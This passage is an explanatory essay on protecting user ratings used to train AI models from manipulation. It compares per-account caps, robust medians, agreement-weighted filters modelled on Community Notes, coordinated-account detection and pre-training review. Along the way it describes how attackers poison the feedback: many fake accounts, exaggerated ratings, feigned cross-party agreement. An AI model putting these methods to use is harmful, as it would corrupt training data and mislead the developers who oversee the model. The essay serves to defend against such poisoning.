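The cap almost eliminates the effect of a single account, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who has a hundred. Lowering it to one rating per account would only force the attacker to use 500 accounts, which a determined group could do. According to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), OpenAI linked over 15,000 accounts to a single campaign, though that campaign was trying to copy its model rather than rate it.

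*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a paper on knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, points out that fake identities in general cost almost nothing to create and gain combined influence as their number grows. Making new accounts wait before their ratings count does little to stop a patient attacker. Requiring a phone number or a subscription makes fake accounts more expensive, but it also excludes honest users who have neither.

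A cap on each user's influence has a drawback even when everyone rates honestly. Someone who carefully rates 50 answers has no more influence than someone who rates five, even though her longer record makes it easier to correct for her strictness.

### Robust averages

When ratings are averaged, a rater can move the result closer to her own view by exaggerating. Suppose nine people give an answer 80 points and a tenth thinks it deserves 60. If she rates it 60, the average is 78. If she rates it 0, the average is 72. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines training as strategyproof if no rater can benefit from misreporting her preferences. Ordinary training on human choices is not strategyproof when raters can misreport how consistently they prefer one answer over another, according to a result cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice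 Structure of Alignment* (2026).

Using the median, or middle rating, removes the incentive in this example, because the median is 80 whether she says 60 or 0. But if she is the only person who rated the answer, the median is her own rating. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the median is the majority's verdict, so an answer that 51% of users like gets the same score as one that 99% like.

Allouah and colleagues therefore adjust the median so that no voter can move a score by more than a chosen limit L. With ratings measured from a neutral value of zero, the score is the number z that minimises

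z² / (2L) + Σ |z − rating|

The sum alone would give the median, and the first term pulls the result towards zero. If L is 2, one malicious rating of −100 on an otherwise unrated answer lowers its score only to −2. Ten malicious raters could lower it to −20, so this method also fails against an attacker with many accounts. The method limits honest raters too. If three people give an answer +30, its score is only 6, and it takes 15 such ratings to reach 30. Good answers on rare topics therefore get little credit.

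### Weighting raters by agreement

A developer can also give more weight to users who tend to agree with trusted raters or with the consensus. X does something similar in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Its algorithm favours notes that people with different leanings find helpful. It also excludes raters when fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match its results.

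Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran this algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The filter worked while dishonest raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer detected them, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. Raters who targeted only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of the total to suppress them, and other notes were unaffected. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that well-placed accounts can also manipulate the algorithm by first pretending to agree across party lines to gain trust.

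Filtering by agreement can also remove the ratings of honest minorities. Suppose an assistant recommends walking routes as step-free, but 40% of them have steps. Wheelchair users, who make up 10 of every 100 raters, notice the steps and click thumbs-down, while the other 90 find the same answers convincing and click thumbs-up. Wheelchair users then agree with the majority only 60% of the time, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the filter removes all their ratings. Approval of the bad routes rises from 90% to 100%.

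To avoid this, a developer can measure agreement only on questions with an established answer, and include wheelchair users among the trusted raters. But a dishonest user can answer those questions correctly and lie about the rest. The developer also has to know in advance which minorities have relevant knowledge.

### Finding coordinated accounts

Accounts that one group controls may sign up together, ask similar questions and rate at similar times. Their effect can also be visible, as in Truong and colleagues' simulation, where a coordinated attack cut the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published from about 20% to 1% without affecting other notes.

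A detector for fake raters will also flag some honest users. Suppose 1,000 of a million raters are fake, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It flags 900 fake accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Discarding the ratings of 1% of honest users does little harm if those users are a random sample, and much less harm than banning them would.

Honest ratings that look coordinated usually have a common cause. For example, students in one class may ask the same homework question within an hour. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of users protested within hours. If they had all clicked thumbs-down on the new model, their ratings would have looked much like an attack, and discarding them would have hidden a sincere complaint.

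### Reviewing ratings before training

Developers usually have time to check ratings before training on them. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), for example, explains that Meta planned to retrain its chatbot in large batches instead of updating it during conversations. But people can't read every rating. At one minute each, a million ratings would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

Random checks are unlikely to expose a small attack. If 100 malicious ratings are hidden among 10,000 honest ones, a reviewer who reads a random 1% will see one of them on average, and has about a 37% chance of seeing none. A single false rating may also look like an ordinary mistake. Reviewers can find attacks more efficiently by grouping ratings by subject and looking for subjects where many ratings support the same unusual claim. They then need to check the claim itself.

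Where a program can check the answer, as with code, the developer can use the result as the reward instead of ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt. For other tasks, the developer can ask the old and new models the same questions about subjects that received many ratings and have someone check any factual claim that has changed.
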